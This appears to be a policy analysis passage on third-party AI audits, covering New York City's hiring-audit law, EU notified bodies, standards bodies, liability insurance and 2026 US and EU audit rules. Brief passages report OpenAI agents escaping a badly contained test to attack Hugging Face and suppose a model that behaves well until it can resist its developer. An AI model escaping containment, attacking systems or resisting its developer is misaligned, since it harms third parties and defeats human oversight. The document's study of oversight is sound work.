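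An experiment could compare the effects of access and money. A company could plant 20 faults in a copy of its monitoring system and ask several similar teams to find them. Some teams would get the access an employee has and others only an outside connection, and half of each group would have double the usual budget. Suppose the outside teams found five faults on average with the usual budget and six with double. If teams with employee-like access found 12 on the usual budget, lack of access would clearly be the greater limit. If doubling their budget raised that to 18, money would matter a great deal too, but donors would get much more for it after the company had granted access.

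## Whether laws, standards and insurance create demand for good audits

A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access can also limit what they may see, as OpenAI did in November 2026. A law requiring audits can bring auditors customers where voluntary demand is weak. But a company that buys an audit only because the law requires it may want the cheapest one that complies.

Supporters of AI audits disagree about whether legal requirements lead to thorough testing. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, said that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. He thought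 this could also make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required AI audits for longer than almost anyone else. Its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

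The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. A rejected candidate might, however, cite the result in a discrimination lawsuit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

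The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these criteria. An employer that expects an embarrassing audit can avoid it by telling recruiters to give the tool's score slightly less weight. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

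The city did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

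Weak enforcement probably explains this record better than low fines do. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but each day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer could owe more than half a million dollars for a year of unlawful use. The city hardly ever looked for violations, so employers had little reason to fear these fines.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) attributes the law's apparent failure to change employers' behaviour to its narrow scope. The Comptroller's findings suggest that weak enforcement also contributed. A broader scope would have put more employers in breach, but the city would still have had to identify those employers.

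### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP implants

European governments have relied on private certifiers for decades. Before a company can sell a riskier medical device in the European Union, it must get a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has approved to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP had hired, certified its quality system and visited the factory regularly for more than a decade. It announced its visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported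 that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it and that it had no duty to test the implants themselves. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the rules. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

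A certifier paid by the state could also have missed hidden drums of silicone on an announced visit, so PIP's fraud does not by itself show that PIP's payments made its certifier lenient. Better evidence of shopping around comes from 2012, when journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerous metal hip implant, approached several notified bodies, and reported that some were willing to approve it.

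The EU responded mainly by more closely supervising notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices. Experts from several countries and the European Commission now jointly assess each body before it can certify devices, so a company can't benefit as easily from one lax national regulator. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that certify them.

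The stricter rules also made certifiers scarcer. Many existing certifiers did not qualify or did not apply, and manufacturers faced long waits for new certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers to meet the rules from 2024 at the latest to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The shortage would probably be worse in AI, where only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models.

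The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, mostly to check AI in products that already need a certificate, such as medical devices, along with some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Companies can assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) proposes using the notified-body system as a model for accrediting AI auditors and keeping them independent. She thinks a company should have an internal group, similar to a board's audit committee, that can translate between its lawyers, its engineers and the auditor. She also wants auditors to publish their methods and give each client a short certificate or score that outsiders can understand.

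Langenbucher explains why scholars once expected reputation to keep auditors honest. An auditor with 50 equally large clients would be foolish to approve one client's false claims if getting caught would drive away the other 49. But this argument is weaker if one client pays most of the auditor's fees, or if nobody can tell afterwards that the audit was bad. Both conditions are likely in advanced AI. An evaluator may have only three or four possible clients, and an unsafe model may happen to do no visible harm, so a bad audit could go unnoticed.

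### What auditors check against

AI auditors often have to write the rules they audit against, whereas accountants can check a company's books against published ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she has to help every client define what counts as a good result. Shea Brown, head of the audit firm BABL AI, says that companies use such different tests that their results are hard to compare. He also says clients can't tell which auditors are competent, and he would start by creating an accreditation system. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, so it has an interest in finding these gaps, but the people it interviewed would also lose some freedom under common standards.

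The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have begun to set some rules. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI by adopting a policy, assessing risks, assigning responsibilities, monitoring results and correcting problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against that standard, including the competence and impartiality of their auditors. National accreditation bodies can then check these firms, so a buyer who knows nothing about AI auditing can find a certifier that has been independently checked.

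A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work and gives little information about what its models do. A developer could have a clear process for assessing risks, follow it, and still release a model that helps people break into networks because the process called for a weak test. The French company PIP had a certified quality system while it sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone.

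An honest audit can miss a danger that falls outside its scope. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, give the example of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited a factory there against a code on working conditions that didn't cover whether the building was structurally sound. Similarly, an AI audit of privacy and bias could be accurate without covering whether the system can deceive its operators.

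Standards on how to test models for particular dangers would be more useful, but they take a long time to write. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems that the standards were meant to support. Committees work by consensus, and most members are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so part of the delay comes from members fitting the work around their jobs.

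Standards committee work is unpaid, which also affects who writes the standards. At the midpoint of the salaries METR advertised, one day a week on a committee would cost an employer $70,000 a year. A large AI company could afford this much more easily than a small evaluator could. Committees may therefore have many members whose employers will have to pass the audits and too few who know how to conduct them.

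StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, tries to correct this by giving European experts grants, typically of a few thousand euros, to work on international computing standards, including those for AI. Independent consultants, academics and people from small companies can apply. A grant of €5,000 would pay for about a month of the one-day-a-week commitment, so it may help someone who already wants to attend, but it is unlikely to replace a salary.

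StandICT.eu's impact reports describe the experts it has funded and what they worked on. They are useful evidence that the money reached people on the committees, but many of those people might have taken part anyway. An evaluator could test this by comparing funded experts with applicants who narrowly missed a grant, counting the meetings each person attended and how many of their proposals reached the final text. It would be harder to show that the funding improved the standards or brought them out sooner, because one funded expert in a committee of 50 can't do much about a dispute between governments or companies.

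### Why fire insurers paid for testing

Insurers have sometimes had a stronger reason than governments or manufacturers to want an accurate test. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, tells the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and sometimes set buildings on fire. Insurers had to pay for the damage, so they lost money if the laboratory approved a dangerous device.

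Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. Buyers want safe products, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. Weil does not expect customers to put the same pressure on developers of advanced AI, because many of the people these systems might harm are not customers.

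Weil considers car insurance a closer model. Almost every American state requires drivers to insure against harm they cause to others. Insurers therefore pay when a car hits a pedestrian, and they jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid such crashes. Weil proposes that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do so, charge more for riskier practices, and cover the developer only if it fixed serious problems.

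The policy limit would still make insurers undervalue audits of catastrophic risks. With a limit of $100 million, an audit that reduces the yearly chance of a full claim from 5% to 3% saves the insurer an average of $2 million a year. An audit that reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% saves society an average of $10 million a year, but saves the insurer only $100,000.

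### Whether AI insurers can do the same

AI insurers have little data on serious accidents, whereas fire insurers could learn from thousands of fires. Because serious AI accidents are rare, insurers would need a long time to learn which developers are careless. If ten developers each had a 2% chance of causing a major accident every year, there would be a 36% chance that none of them caused one within five years. Their insurer might conclude that their safety practices were excellent. The developers would also have replaced their models several times by then, so even a long record might be of little use in judging the current ones.

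Weil replies that insurers have often priced new risks, such as satellite launches and computer break-ins, before they had good data, and that they can charge extra when they are unsure. To price AI risks, they could use evaluation results, the amount of computing that went into a model and the developer's release plans. A developer could then lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London cover some losses from chatbot errors.

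His other example, nuclear power, is less encouraging. American insurers formed pools to cover reactors in 1957, but they offered only $60 million per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Some insurers are also wary of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. One reason for caution is that thousands of companies may use the same model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly independent.

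Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe might cost as much. His proposal relies on private insurance for harms that insurers can afford to cover, and on other measures for larger ones. For example, all developers might have to share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear reactor operators do. Courts could impose heavy damages after near misses. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and could be liable for false ones. The government would monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect.

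He also argues that precautions against ordinary accidents reduce the risk of extraordinary ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a badly contained test, and better containment would also help against far more dangerous systems. The argument seems right for security and monitoring, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist its developer, since such a model might produce no insurance claims until it was too late.

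Liability insurance also creates demand for audits only if somebody can make the developer pay for harm. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, insurers will have a much better reason to investigate how developers contain their agents.

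Fathom notes that nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm, which is a problem for auditors. Brown wants insurance designed for AI auditors. It could encourage competent firms to enter the market, and insurers that had to pay for negligent audits would have a reason to check how auditors work.

### The audit rules of 2026

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. California passed two laws about auditors in September, but neither requires developers to be audited. Developers can sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and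 a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

| Rule | Who must undergo an audit | Who audits, and who pays | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor that the developer chooses and pays | 2028, then every year |
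| California SB 813 | Nobody | A verifier approved by the state; the company assessed may pay | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Registered auditors; they pay fees to the state | By January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", with exceptions | Qualified outside evaluators that the developer appoints | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
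| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An external auditor that the company engages | Signed September 2026; not legally binding |

The Illinois law, as the General Assembly passed it, requires a developer to give its auditor access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and can restrict note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's results.

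The audit is narrower than this access suggests. Each developer writes its own safety framework, covering subjects that the law lists. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and assesses its internal controls. If a framework requires only a simple test of hacking ability, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test without finding out how well the model hacks. An ambitious framework also gives the auditor more opportunities to report a failure, so a cautious legal department might prefer a modest one.

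The state may not learn everything the auditor found. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer can remove trade secrets and security information before it sends the report to the state and publishes it with a summary. Officials could therefore know the auditor's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence, like readers of METR's report on Anthropic.

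A developer that skips its audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of sales, and a thorough audit could cost more than the fine. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity.

The law also leaves out some developers that customers can't influence. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit duty applies only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Safe Superintelligence could train a very powerful model and need no audit because it sells nothing. There is a reason for such a threshold, since the fixed costs of audits weigh heavily on small companies, as Faveri and Auld note. But the amount of computing a developer uses would be a better guide than its sales to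 how dangerous its models could become.

The X Radio reports that Illinois legislators changed the bill to answer concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others. They clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire and train staff, but leaves developers without this check for another year.

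Audits under California's SB 813 are voluntary. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. A company might still buy an audit to help defend itself in court, because the law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. An earlier version would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, which would have created much stronger demand for certificates and perhaps for lenient certifiers.

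From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with state law to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, and the public can report misconduct. Registration alone does little to show that an auditor is competent, but auditors who could lose the right to do this work have more reason to be careful.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the state agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university group that conducts two audits a year probably could not.

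The EU Code asks for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, but a developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though it could also excuse a developer that found none because it offered poor terms. The White House accord sets no legal penalty for a company that appoints a weak auditor or none.

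### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have the government license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this "regulatory markets". The government decides what level of safety it wants, licenses private regulators and holds them responsible for achieving it. Developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight.

Supporters think officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that detailed rules would soon be outdated. Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their tests without waiting for a new law. Competition would encourage them to find better and cheaper methods. A verifier that worked for several developers could use what it learned from one to look for the same fault in another's systems, if its contracts allowed it.

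Weil's main objection is that developers would usually choose their own verifier, which would give verifiers the same reason to be lenient that credit rating agencies have. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil argues that it would need enough expertise to question their technical judgments. If it had that expertise, it would have less reason to use private verifiers.

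Checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than conducting all of them, so this last argument is too strong. In the Gujarat experiment, colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. A government with a dozen good evaluators couldn't run the audits itself, but it might be able to repeat one important test from each. It would still need access to the models and the confidence to overrule a well-known verifier.

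Governments could also take the choice of verifier away from developers. An expert report released by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 18 November 2026 asks the state to consider this. Newsom had commissioned the report in September, when he also told agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Hadfield, one of the best-known advocates of licensed verifiers, among the four outside experts who advised on the report.

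The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and license independent organisations to test models throughout training, development and release. The state could revoke the licences of organisations that lacked independence or expertise. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency, the licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. This would close the main gap in the Illinois law. The state could also order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, so an alarming test result could lead to immediate action.

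None of this is binding. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and any bill would have to pass both houses. Congress was considering its own version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would give companies partial protection in court.

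If the state assigned verifiers, developers could not reward lenient ones with more work. But an official might choose the wrong specialist, such as an expert in biological weapons to assess whether a model can deceive its developer. The state could avoid this by dividing an audit into parts and choosing at random among the verifiers licensed for each part. A developer could object to one verifier, for example because it also worked for a rival, but would have to give its reason publicly.

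The California report suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which could unintentionally encourage cheap audits. With a 10% surcharge, a developer would owe $200,000 on a $2 million audit but only $20,000 on a $200,000 one. The state could raise the same money by taxing developers' revenue or computing, which would not make a thorough audit more expensive.

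### How to tell scrutiny from paperwork

New York City could test whether enforcement is enough to make a compulsory audit useful. It could warn a random half of 1,000 large employers by letter that inspectors will examine their hiring tools in six months, and then inspect all 1,000. If 40% of the warned employers had published audits, compared with 5% of the others, the threat of inspection would clearly have led more employers to publish them. The inspectors would also have to check whether the warned employers had fixed or dropped biased tools. If both groups' tools were equally biased, the extra audits would not have reduced bias.

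Illinois's law will cover too few developers for an experiment like this, but its first audits could still be informative. If auditors write 30 reports in three years without mentioning a serious departure from the rules, and whistleblowers and accidents reveal six in that time, the audits have missed important problems. If the auditors instead report 12 departures and developers correct ten of them before anyone is hurt, the law is working. The state would need to see unredacted reports to count the departures fairly.

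Officials should also record when developers change auditors. If developers replaced the auditor after six of ten critical reports but only two of 20 favourable ones, that would be a good reason to let the state choose auditors. A low replacement rate would be harder to interpret, because auditors who feared losing a client might have written fewer critical reports.

One way to test insurers' judgment of AI risk is to check whether their premiums predict accidents. Insurers could publish, without naming clients, how much they charged each group of developers and what they later paid in claims. If developers that paid twice as much per dollar of coverage also produced about twice the claims, this would show that insurers can judge ordinary AI risks. Learning whether they can judge catastrophic risks would take much longer, and public evaluators would have to examine those risks in the meantime.
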